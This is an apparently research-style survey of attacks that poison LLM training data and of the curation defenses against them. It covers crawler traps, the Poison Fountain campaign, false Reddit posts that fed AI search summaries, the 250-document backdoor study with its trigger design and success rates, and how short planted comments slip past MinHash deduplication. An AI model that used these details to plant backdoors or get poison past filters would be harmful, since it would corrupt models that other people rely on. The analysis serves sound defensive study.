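A host is a single site name, such as blog.example.org, and one domain can have many. In October 2024, Nagel wrote that the approach was still the same apart from minor changes to weights and thresholds. Under the 2022 limits, a new domain could supply at most one page in two million of a crawl the size of the December 2025 archive. But the limits apply to the number of addresses, and each page can be long. Since March 2025, Common Crawl has kept up to 5 MiB of each page, enough for several books, up from 1 MiB.

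Few sites come near their limits. The August 2026 archive had 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million domains, an average of 65 per domain. One site owner writing for Search Engine Journal found that the July crawl had 42 of the 97 pages in his sitemap, and that one of his articles was in only one of the last twelve crawls. In *New to Common Crawl*, an older discussion on the foundation's mailing list, someone explained that the crawler is unlikely to include low-ranking domains, and that the foundation had excluded about 350,000 domains as spam. An expired domain may have an advantage because links from other sites can keep its rank up after the owner leaves.

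In October 2017, Common Crawl saved 56 million pages from a cluster of spam sites that existed mainly to link to one another. The pages came from 70,000 domains and made up 1.5% of the whole crawl. Common Crawl responded by limiting the number of subdomains it visits per domain and by looking for low-ranking domains with suspiciously many subdomains or outgoing links. Once it identifies a few members of a cluster, it can follow the links between them to find the rest. Nagel's figures are for raw pages, so we can't tell from them how much of the cluster's text would have passed a curation pipeline.

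Zhang and colleagues measured how much junk reached the crawl from sites that deliberately serve it to crawlers. Some site owners want to waste crawlers' time with endless generated pages, and others want to spoil training data. The researchers found eight such sites disclosed on Reddit and searched for their addresses in Common Crawl's archives from January to June 2026. Three of the sites had supplied a total of 564 distinct junk documents.

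Most of these, 495, came from a maze that generates new linked pages for as long as a crawler keeps following the links. The crawler saved 511 of the maze's pages over the six months, about 85 per crawl. Two more sites, which nobody had mentioned on Reddit, belonged to the developer of a similar tool and supplied another 4,353 documents.

The other five addresses supplied none. One blocked AI crawlers, and another returned only rate-limit errors. A third built its text in the visitor's browser, so the saved page was empty. A fourth served ordinary blog posts, and the fifth had no record in the archive.

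Zhang and colleagues also checked what happens to maze pages after capture. Two crawls from 2025 had saved 36 of the pages, so they searched the parts of FineWeb made from those crawls, over 443 million documents. They found one maze page, and its recorded time matched the crawler's visit to the second. That is 2.8% of the 36 saved pages, close to the 3.0% of archived maze pages that passed their reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline, although a single page is too few to estimate a rate on its own.

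## Campaigns that feed bad data to crawlers, and the study they cite

Some people who serve junk to crawlers belong to what TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes as a growing movement. Its members hope to feed future models so much corrupted material that the models become less useful. That aim is indiscriminate poisoning, but the campaign that states it most plainly took its idea from a study of backdoors.

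### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain began in early January 2026. Its makers supply bad training text and ask website owners to hide links to it on their pages for AI crawlers to follow. A source inside the project told the technology newspaper The Register that the text is computer code with logic errors and other bugs, according to Landymore's (2026) summary of the report, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*.

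The makers of Poison Fountain want to slow AI down. They write on their website that they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who became one of the field's best-known critics, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. They therefore want to "inflict damage" on AI. The insider told The Register that nobody can stop the technology now that it has spread around the world, and called Poison Fountain a weapon. The insider also said that the members work for major US AI companies. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site that also relied on The Register, reported that there are five members and that only some work for such companies.

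Faulty code may be harder to filter out than scrambled sentences because it looks much like working code. When the project launched, Landymore thought it was unclear how many sites would join and whether AI companies could filter out the material. The press coverage gives no count of participating sites and cites no tests of training a model on the code.

### Crawler traps

Nepenthes is a free program that generates endless web pages whose links lead only to more such pages, and it deliberately delivers them slowly. Its pseudonymous author, Aaron B, said in 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* that a site owner can use it to bury real pages under so many false addresses that a crawler is unlikely to find them, or to try to waste an AI company's computing power and disk space. Aaron B called the program partly a work of art and partly an expression of rage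 at what the internet has become.

According to Aaron B, crawlers have fetched the maze's pages millions of times, but a company can fetch a page without training on it. Someone who claimed to run an AI company wrote on a discussion forum that such traps are easy to avoid, and Aaron B replied that the server logs showed even Google's crawler getting caught in this one. The United Nations University mentions reports that OpenAI's crawler has escaped. Even if a crawler can't recognise a maze, a limit on the number of pages per site, like the one Common Crawl uses, stops an endless site from filling a corpus.

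Iocaine was inspired by Nepenthes but has a more hostile purpose. Its maker hopes to slowly poison the data of companies whose crawlers ignore robots.txt, the file in which a site asks crawlers to stay away. Iocaine is a reverse proxy, a server that answers requests on a website's behalf, and it sends unwanted crawlers into a maze of garbage. Other tools, including Marko and Markov-tarpit, build their mazes with Markov chains, which choose each word based on the word or words just before it. Short phrases can sound natural, but the page as a whole is meaningless.

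The United Nations University also suggests that this gibberish could degrade training data and lead to model collapse, the decline that can follow when models learn from the output of earlier models. It gives no measurements to support this. The best evidence is still the single maze page that Zhang and colleagues found in FineWeb.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers a milder trap, meant to waste crawlers' resources and identify them. When the trap launched, AI crawlers were sending more than 50 billion requests a day to Cloudflare's network, just under 1% of the total. According to Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), blocking a crawler can prompt its operator to try another approach, so the company instead shows suspected crawlers invisible links to pages that a language model wrote in advance. Ordinary visitors and verified crawlers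 don't see the links. Few people would follow four links into irrelevant text, so Cloudflare uses these visits to improve its bot detection.

Cloudflare didn't want to spread misinformation, so the decoys in its AI Labyrinth present real scientific facts unrelated to the site they protect. If they reached a training corpus, they would do harm mainly by taking up tokens that more useful text could have filled. Cloudflare still offers the tool, according to its documentation page, which it updated in August 2026.

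### False news on Reddit

A Reddit group invents news stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls the group r/poison and reports that it gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. Reddit calls it r/poisonai in its statement. Its members have claimed, for example, that a Korean pop group would record with Kanye West. In June, their posts about Donald Trump led AI summaries in the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that he had died of rabies.

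The group's members wanted to draw attention to problems with AI, according to Schurter (2026) in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*. DuckDuckGo replied on Reddit that someone had "deliberately tricked" its tool and that the company had fixed the answer, as quoted in The Western Journal's *DuckDuckGo's AI Assistant Claims Trump and Vance Have Died from Rabies*. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the posts were clearly satire.

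This episode probably involved no training, though it is often described as poisoning a model. A search assistant looks up pages when a user asks a question and has a model summarise them, so a false page can change the answer while the model stays the same. The timing fits this explanation, because pretraining alone takes weeks and developers collect the data beforehand. The posts dated Trump's death to 7 June, and screenshots of the false summary were circulating by 27 June. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who invented an article about journalists who excel at eating hot dogs. Google's chatbot, among others, was repeating it within 24 hours.

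Researchers at Cornell University have studied this route through search. Krytyka Polityczna's *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem* reports that in their tests, user-written text such as posts appeared in the answers to about half of the queries, and as few as 13 planted words could make an AI agent pass on manipulated content. The planted words worked best when they closely resembled the user's question. An attacker can use this to influence one answer, but it doesn't lower a model's general quality.

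The group's posts could still end up in a later training corpus, where each would act as a targeted false claim about one subject. Nobody has measured whether this has happened with any of these efforts, partly because outsiders can't see the training data and have no model trained without the junk for comparison. Developers could make that comparison but say little about it. According to Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, which relays a MakeUseOf article, OpenAI is one of the few developers to have acknowledged that its crawlers run into poisoning attempts, and companies clean their data before training.

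### The 250-document experiment

Poison Fountain's makers have no results of their own and rely on other people's research. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* traces the idea to research on how practical poisoning is, which Red Hot Cyber identifies as a study Anthropic took part in. That study is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published in October 2025.

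The researchers tested whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

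Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, a short and unusual string, and then several hundred tokens picked at random. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table uses that average to calculate the small share of the training data they made up in the main runs.

| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents | Average distance between poisoned documents |
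|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1.04 billion tokens |

The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 passages it had not seen in training, with and without the trigger at the end, and comparing the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They judged a rise of 50 to be a visible breakdown into gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 were never enough. Models of different sizes also began to break down after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, even though the largest had by then read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

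Another set of experiments, which took less compute, tested a different backdoor. The researchers took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original training and continued training it with some poisoned samples, in which the text switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the samples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. It required somewhat more poisoned samples when they were concentrated in fewer batches, the groups of samples a model processes before each update. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, but they didn't test this directly.

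They also fitted formulas to the results. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model that they fine-tuned (trained further on a small dataset) to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the fit was

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where ASR is the attack success rate, n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, reaching 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The formula for Pythia doesn't contain n at all. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact numbers matter less than how little n affects them.

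Nobody has shown that the pattern continues at the scale of current commercial models. The Olmo 3 mix is about 23 times as large as the biggest training set in the study, and Beam's training run is about 90 times as large. But the attacks' success didn't weaken with size anywhere in the range the researchers tested.

### Why a trigger needs so few examples

A simple model of prediction explains why the share of poison matters so little for a backdoor. Suppose that a context c, meaning the text just before the next token, appears with frequency p(c) in clean text and r(c) in the attacker's text, and that the poison rate is ε. A predictor that minimised the average loss on the mixed data would give the next token x the probability

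q(x | c) = (1 − w) × p(x | c) + w × r(x | c), where w = ε r(c) / [(1 − ε) p(c) + ε r(c)].

Here p(x | c) is the probability that x follows c in clean text, r(x | c) is the same probability in the attacker's text, and w is the share of all appearances of c that come from the attacker.

After a trigger that never occurs in clean text, p(c) is zero and w is 1, however small ε is. The best prediction is therefore gibberish, and adding more clean text doesn't change that. But if an ordinary phrase appears 250 times in poisoned documents and 10 million times in clean ones, w is 0.0025%, and more clean text lowers it further.

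Real models need repeated examples to learn the best prediction, which is probably why 100 documents failed and 250 worked. The researchers point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the longer stretches of clean text between poisoned documents. When the researchers kept training poisoned Pythia models on clean data, the backdoor's success rate declined gradually, and in one experiment it fell approximately with the logarithm of the number of further steps.

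Examples that oppose the planted behaviour weaken it much faster. The researchers had also planted the switch to German in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, by fine-tuning it. When they fine-tuned it again on about 100 German questions with English answers, the attack's success rate fell below 30%. If poisoned text is meant to damage a model's ordinary English, almost every clean document opposes the planted behaviour.

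### What happened without the trigger

The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, which the researchers counted as a success but which would be a failure for Poison Fountain.

The main experiment also couldn't have detected a small decline in the models' general quality. All 72 models were trained on at least 100 poisoned documents, so there was no clean model to compare them with. The researchers compared each model's output with and without the trigger, and they published no held-out losses or benchmark scores for these models.

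They did run such a comparison for Pythia. They resumed its original training 1,000 steps before the end, gave it five batches of only poisoned samples, and finished with 995 clean steps. At 1,024 samples per batch, that was more than 5,000 poisoned samples, about 20 times as many as the 250 documents in the main experiment. They then compared it with the original clean model on eight benchmarks. Four scores rose, by at most 0.6 percentage points, three fell and one stayed the same. The largest change was a 1.0-point drop on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. The researchers' LogiQA score for the clean model differed by 1.5 points from the score its makers reported, so a one-point change is probably noise.

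This is reassuring but only rough evidence. Benchmarks can miss a small loss of quality, and the clean steps at the end gave the model time to recover. Also, the poison was German translation, which is much closer to normal text than random tokens are.

In the Pythia runs, poisoning never made the models switch to German more often after ordinary text, but they sometimes switched after a phrase that resembled the trigger. Further training on clean data quickly corrected most of these mistakes but left much of the backdoor in place.

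The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and its score on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 95% to 75%. The score of a copy fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without poison fell further, to 50%. Each score rests on only 100 questions, but the poison clearly wasn't the main cause of the decline. The fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions, and the researchers think part of the decline came from the models no longer answering with a letter.

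### What 250 documents would do without a trigger

If the 420,000 poisoned tokens had no trigger and resembled ordinary text, they would have a weight of about 0.00016% in the predictions of the study's largest model. For the ideal predictor described above, this would raise the clean held-out loss by at most about two millionths of a nat, far too little for any developer to measure. Poisoning 0.1% of the Olmo 3 mix would take about 14,000 times as many tokens.

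The comparison is only slightly better for Poison Fountain's faulty code, which competes mainly with other code. The Olmo 3 mix contains roughly 415 billion tokens of code, so 420,000 faulty tokens would make up about one in a million. The same amount of text could have more influence on a rarely discussed subject, such as a little-used programming library, because there would be little correct text to outweigh it. But that would be targeted poisoning. To lower a model's general quality this way, an attacker would have to poison a great many subjects, each requiring more text.

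## Deduplication against bulk and repeated text

The easiest way for an attacker to produce a lot of text is to write a little and copy it. Curation pipelines already delete most copies, whether or not an attacker made them, because repeated text is common on the web and makes models worse.

### What repetition does to a model

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of the effect of repeated text in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. Ninety percent came from text that appeared only once, and the rest came from a small subset, equal to 0.1% of the total, repeated 100 times. An 800-million-parameter model trained on this mix predicted new text only about as well as a model half its size trained without the repeated text (400 million parameters according to the abstract, nearly 340 million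 according to the body of the paper).

The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the 800-million-parameter model had read 125 training tokens per parameter and developers have since settled on roughly 20. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with modern training budgets and six models of 34 to 344 million parameters. It again gave a tenth of the tokens to repeated text, but varied the repetition from a large pool repeated a few times to a tiny pool repeated thousands of times.

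The loss on held-out text was highest at intermediate repeat counts, where it was 1.0–4.2% above that of a clean run. For the largest model, the worst case was about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens, which left it with the loss a clean run would have reached with 67% of the computation. If the repeated text had merely been useless, it would have wasted roughly a tenth of the computation by taking the place of useful text. The actual waste was a third, so the copies also taught the model something harmful. The researchers fitted the conversion from loss to computation on only six runs, so they treat the peak as robust and the exact percentages as estimates.

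A simple regression model that includes only some of the relevant variables can explain the peak in damage. All copies of an example share the same values for the missing variables, so the model fits a coincidence as if it were a well-supported pattern. A tiny pool of repeated examples does less damage because the model can memorise it easily, and a large pool repeated a few times is close to ordinary data.

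The worst repeat count fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to 155 for the largest. The fitted curve, R = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^(−0.96) for a model of N parameters, gives about 8 for a model of 7 billion parameters. But the curve drops below one repeat at around 62 billion parameters, which makes no sense, and the researchers warn against using it for exact predictions at that scale.

Repeating good text can be harmless or even useful. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) reported in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training on a whole corpus up to four times is almost as good as training on new data, but that by 40 times further repeats no longer help. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text one to seven times within a fixed training budget. Loss on new mathematical text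 was lowest at about five repeats, and the other three kinds did best with fewer. This is consistent with the peak that Chudnovsky and colleagues found, because Li and colleagues measured loss on the same kind of text that they repeated, and each repeat gave that kind a larger share of the training.

Developers therefore want to choose which text to repeat in training, so Ettinger and colleagues removed repetition from the Olmo 3 web text before repeating the best pages.

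The experiments on harmful repetition are less encouraging for an attacker than they look, because the repeated text made up a tenth of all tokens. In the Olmo 3 mix, that would be 593 billion tokens. The experiments don't show what happens at a share of 0.1% or less.

### Exact copies and repeated passages

The simplest method computes a hash of each document's text and deletes every document whose hash has already appeared. It is fast, but two copies of an article that differ only in the date at the top have different hashes, so both stay in the dataset.

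*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes a pipeline that deduplicates text with a Bloom filter, a compact table that records which items have appeared without storing them, though it occasionally reports a false match. The developers also tested exact, substring and MinHash deduplication, and chose the Bloom filter for its low memory use and consistent results. In their comparison, MinHash did poorly on its own but much better when combined with a Bloom filter.

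Substring matching looks for passages, such as cookie notices or footers, that recur in otherwise different documents. Ettinger and colleagues used a suffix array, which sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it. Identical passages are therefore adjacent in the list, so a program can find them without comparing every pair of documents. They deleted repeats of any passage of 500 bytes or more, but kept at least one occurrence. They also deleted short scraps caught between two repeated passages.

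### Near-copies and the banding formula

MinHash finds documents that are almost the same. It begins by cutting each document into overlapping pieces called shingles. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a Somali corpus, uses runs of three words, while *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), on a multilingual one, uses runs of five characters. The similarity of two documents with shingle sets A and B is their Jaccard similarity,

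J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of shingles they share divided by the number that occur in either.

Suppose a 100-word page has 98 different three-word shingles. Changing one word in the middle alters three of them, so the old and new versions share 95 of 101 distinct shingles and have a similarity of 0.94. Changing every tenth word alters about 30, and the similarity drops to about 0.53.

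Storing and comparing all the shingles of billions of pages would be too slow, so MinHash applies a hash function to every shingle in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Each shingle in two documents' combined set is equally likely to give the smallest result, so the documents have the same minimum with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short signature, and the share of positions where two signatures match estimates the similarity. With 64 functions and a true similarity of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.06.

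That still leaves too many pairs to compare. Banding solves this by cutting each signature into b bands of r values and comparing two documents only if they agree on every value in at least one band. If their similarity is s, they agree on a given band with probability s^r and miss it with probability 1 − s^r. The chance that the program compares them is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With 20 bands of 5 values, a pair with a similarity of 0.8 matches in any one band with probability s^r = 0.328. The chance of missing all 20 bands is 0.672²⁰, or about 0.0004, so the program compares the pair with probability 0.9996. That probability falls to 0.47 at a similarity of 0.5 and to 0.05 at 0.3. The table also applies the formula to the settings of two real corpora.

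| Bands and values per band | Similarity 0.8 | Similarity 0.5 | Similarity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bands of 5 (example) | 99.96% | 47% | 5% |
| 16 bands of 4, *SomaliWeb v1* | 99.98% | 64% | 12% |
| 14 bands of 8, *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | 92% | 5% | 0.1% |

Using more values per band saves computation but misses more true near-copies. Both corpora then apply a similarity threshold of 0.8 to the compared pairs, so a comparison doesn't always lead to a deletion.

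Simhash, an alternative, gives similar texts fingerprints that differ in few bits. *Institutional Books* (2026) applies it to about 1.4 billion paragraphs of scanned books. It gives each paragraph a 128-bit fingerprint, cuts the fingerprint into six bands, and counts two paragraphs as duplicates if at most five bits differ. Five differing bits can affect at most five bands, so duplicates always match in at least one. The search fits in 48 GB of memory. If more than 30,000 paragraphs share a band, the program logs a warning and skips that comparison. The book collection never reached this limit, but on a web corpus the limit could leave the largest groups of near-identical spam in place.

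### Copies in meaning

A paraphrase or translation shares few shingles with its original. A developer can detect such copies by using a neural network to turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The developer can then delete documents whose embeddings are too close to another document's.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues found in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) that such copies matter more as models improve. They altered or translated 1,000 web texts and compared the parameter changes that each original and its altered version would cause in training. In weak models, the direction of the change depended mostly on surface features such as language and capital letters. As models got stronger, a text and its translation changed the parameters in increasingly similar directions.

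Their simplified theory expresses this as an effective number of independent documents,

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K),

where n is the number of documents read, K the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similarly the model treats two wordings of one meaning. A million documents with 100,000 distinct meanings count as about 500,000 if ρ is 0.1, but only about 170,000 if it is 0.5. The researchers couldn't train models large enough to test this with real paraphrases, so they used exact repeats as a worst case. Small models lost little when the pool of distinct documents was limited, and larger ones lost much more. A small trial run could therefore miss the harm that repetition does to the full-size model.

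Deduplication by meaning takes a lot of computation at web scale because a neural network has to process every document. Kazdan and colleagues embedded 192 million documents. The Olmo 3 web pool has 9.7 billion after ordinary deduplication, about 50 times as many. At 768 numbers per document and four bytes per number, the pool's embeddings would take up about 30 TB, not much less than its 36.5 TB of text. Comparing every pair would mean 47 billion billion comparisons, so developers would have to rely on approximate search. The method can also delete useful text, such as one of two independent explanations of photosynthesis, because they mean much the same thing.

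### What recent pipelines use

The recent pipelines in the table all find near-copies with MinHash, and none of the deduplication steps they describe compares meanings.

| Source | How it confirms near-copies | Which copy it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues | Full Jaccard comparison within each cluster | The most recently crawled |
| *Mix, MinHash, and Match* | Similarity estimated from signatures | One per cluster |
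| *SomaliWeb v1* | Exact Jaccard similarity | One per cluster |
| *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese | Matching signatures, with no further check described | One per cluster, with a weight |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Edit distance between the tokens | The one from the preferred or better source |

Edit distance counts the tokens that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. Reflection designed the Beam pipeline to be fast and to catch as many copies as possible, accepting that it will delete some documents that aren't copies. Since crawls keep adding pages, the system in *FOLD* (2026) avoids deduplicating the whole corpus again each time by checking new documents against those already admitted. Its speed stayed stable as the corpus grew.

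The Olmo 3 rule keeps the newest copy of a document, so someone who republished an article with a few altered sentences could displace the original. Beam favors copies from better sources, which makes this harder. The Portuguese corpus gives more weight to documents with more copies, for developers who want to repeat them in training. A poisoned text that appeared on many sites could therefore gain influence. The corpus's makers cap the weight of very large clusters because these usually consist of spam or boilerplate.

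Ettinger and colleagues also split their documents into 32 shards and searched for near-copies only within each shard. If documents went to shards at random, up to 32 near-copies of a page could survive, even if an attacker published a million.

### What gets through

Deduplication therefore works well against bulk copying. It removes identical pages, templates with a few words swapped, and boilerplate that recurs across a site. But it only measures resemblance, so it can't remove text that a program generates anew for each page. Two pages of random words share almost no shingles, and a language model can write the same false claim in thousands of different ways. Quality filters, which evaluate each page on its own, must remove such text.

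A short passage added to someone else's page also gets through deduplication, because it hardly changes how much the page resembles others. This is probably why deduplication had no effect on the planted comments in the simulation by Graf and colleagues. Two unrelated 1,000-word articles with the same 37-word comment underneath share about 35 of 2,035 three-word shingles, a similarity of 0.017. With 20 bands of 5, the chance that the program compares them is about three in a hundred million.

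Substring matching compares passages instead of whole pages, but a comment of that length has only about 230 characters, and the minimum match for Olmo 3 is 500 bytes. An attacker could post the same comment everywhere and it would still be too short to match.

Deduplication may even help the attacker. If the crawler saved an article before and after the attacker commented on it, the two versions would have a similarity of about 0.96 and land in the same cluster. A pipeline that keeps the most recent copy would then delete the clean version.

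## Quality filters and rewriting

Text that gets past deduplication still has to pass filters that assess each page by itself. Pipelines usually run the filters that need the least compute first, starting with address blocklists, counting rules and language identification, followed by small classifiers and sometimes scoring by a language model.

Quality filters catch some kinds of poison more easily than others. Random characters differ from normal writing in almost every measurable way. Word salad, which strings real words together without meaning, differs in fewer ways. Machine-generated filler is grammatical but has little content. Fluent falsehoods and faulty code can look exactly like good pages.

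### Blocklists, counting rules and language

An address blocklist excludes pages by site, regardless of their text, so it has no threshold to set and works against every kind of poison. But it works only once someone has noticed the site, and it doesn't stop poison on a newly registered domain or in a comment on a respectable blog.

The counting rules, which removed most of the Olmo 3 documents, measure only the form of a page, such as its length, symbols and repetition. Random characters usually break several rules at once, and a page that repeats one sentence breaks the repetition rule. Filler, falsehoods and most word salad have ordinary word lengths and punctuation, so the rules rarely stop them.

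Developers used to choose the thresholds mostly by looking at samples. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, chose them more systematically for FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl archives. They compared two versions of a 2013 crawl, one of which lacked every page that also appeared in a newer crawl. The pages left in that version contained more adverts, keyword lists and badly formatted text. The researchers calculated more than 50 statistics for both versions and looked for values that were more common in the worse one, which gave them 16 candidate rules. For example, pages on which at most 12% of the lines end with punctuation were much more common in the worse version.

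They then tested the rules by training models of 1.71 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each, changing only the data. They kept three rules, which together removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. This gain was small, but larger than the gain from the best rule in C4, an older Google corpus. That rule deleted every line without final punctuation, which removed about 30% of the tokens.

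FineWeb did adopt most of C4's other rules, including one that drops any page containing a curly bracket. Many programming languages use curly brackets, so this rule removes a lot of code from web pages, working or broken. Developers who want code in their training data take it from other sources or treat technical pages separately, as Reflection did for Beam. None of the rules described here involves running the code to see if it works.

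Language identification comes next. Both FineWeb and Olmo 3 use fastText, a small and very fast program that classifies a text by its words and short runs of words. They keep a page if fastText gives at least about a 65% probability that it is in English. Olmo 3 also requires at least two very common English words. Random characters usually fail, but a page of scrambled English sentences probably passes because its words are English.

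Judging by the pass rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for crawler traps and ordinary pages in their reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline, these steps cut the junk's share of documents by about two-thirds. Nearly all the junk came from one maze, so junk from other generators could pass more or less often.

### Classifiers trained on good text

A quality classifier learns from two sets of text, one that developers consider good and one of ordinary web pages. It then gives every page in the crawl a score for how much it resembles the good set. For an ideal classifier trained on equal amounts of both, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write the score of a page x as

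s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_good(x) and p_web(x) are the probabilities of such a page in the two sets. A kind of page that is three times as common in the good set as on the web scores 0.75, and one that is equally common in both scores 0.5. Developers usually set the threshold as a share of pages. They score a sample of the crawl, find the score that, say, 10% of the pages exceed, and keep only pages above it.

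Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared such classifiers with other filters at equal computation in *DataComp-LM*. In each run they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28.8 billion tokens using a fixed recipe. They scored each model with CORE, an average over 22 benchmarks in which 0 means random guessing and 100 a perfect score.

| Filter added to rules and deduplication | CORE |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
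| Top 20% of pages by PageRank | 26.1 |
| Removal of pages similar in meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier on text embeddings | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is helpful | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity under a small reference model | 29.0 |
| High confidence of the same model in the page's words | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The text classifier that needed the least compute did best, although the researchers say they couldn't properly study the variation between runs, so differences of a few tenths may be noise. Two of the filters that helped rely on a reference model trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. A perplexity filter is well suited to catching gibberish, because no model can predict random characters or scrambled words. Machine-generated filler is easy to predict, so a filter that prefers low perplexity may favour it.

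The choice of good examples used to train the filter mattered more than the type of filter. In a larger test with 6.9-billion-parameter models, Li and colleagues trained the fastText classifier on collections of instructions with answers and on highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Training on the top 10% of pages gave a CORE score of 41.0. Using Wikipedia as the good examples gave 35.7, and using pages that Reddit users had linked to gave 34.7. A model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, a public corpus filtered with rules and deduplication but no such classifier, scored 36.9. The comparison isn't exact, because RefinedWeb's pages came from a different pool, but it suggests that a classifier trained on the wrong examples can be worse than none.

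A stricter threshold also helped. The score was 41.0 with the top 10% kept, 39.8 with the top 15%, and 38.7 with the top 20%.

Classifiers for other languages also depend on their training examples. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compares three Arabic fastText classifiers trained on different data, and their accuracy on the same annotated pages ranged from poor to good.

### Scoring by a language model

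A large language model can assess a page much more thoroughly than fastText, but running one on trillions of tokens takes a lot of compute. *MiniCPM4* (2025) gives this as the reason for choosing a fastText filter, although it describes classifiers based on language models as generally stronger.

To build FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value at school level, then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings. Applying the small model to all of FineWeb still took 6,000 GPU hours. They chose a cut-off of 3 because, of those they tried, it gave the best balance between performance on knowledge tests and on other benchmarks. At that cut-off, the small model agreed well with Llama 3, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed pages and false alarms) of 82%, but this doesn't measure whether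 Llama 3's ratings were correct.

Penedo and colleagues trained models of the same size on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model scored higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects (37% versus 33%), and on the ARC science questions (57% versus 46%).

A language model could in principle also check whether a page is true, which filters that use less compute don't attempt. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) uses a language model to find problems in pretraining data, and its instructions include "factually sound and logically complete" among the qualities of good text. However, the model may not have learned the relevant facts, especially on obscure subjects.

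In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tested how much such checks help. They had Gemini 3 Flash count the incorrect factual claims, the reasoning steps and the invalid reasoning steps in part of ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token corpus. An AI agent then searched for the best way to select training pages using these counts, evaluating each selection by training a small model on it. The best method lowered held-out loss by only 0.17% compared with choosing pages at random. Selecting by perplexity alone did almost as well, and the difference between the two methods was much smaller than the variation between random selections.

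This doesn't show that errors are harmless. The held-out text came from the same corpus and presumably had the same kinds of errors, so a model that had learned to avoid them would gain little.

The same study found that familiar filters can make clean data worse for training. It applied them to ClimbMix, which had already been carefully selected, and compared the results with a random sample of the same size. At all five model sizes, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, a classifier modelled on the one from DataComp-LM made the held-out loss 5–6% worse, and a perplexity filter made it 1–3% worse. This comparison favours the random sample, which resembles the held-out text by construction, but benchmark scores at the largest size were lower too. The best of 1,200 selection rules proposed by AI agents lowered the loss by at most 0.2%. Most of the benefit of filtering seems to come from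 the first careful selection.

### Why the scores reflect style and source

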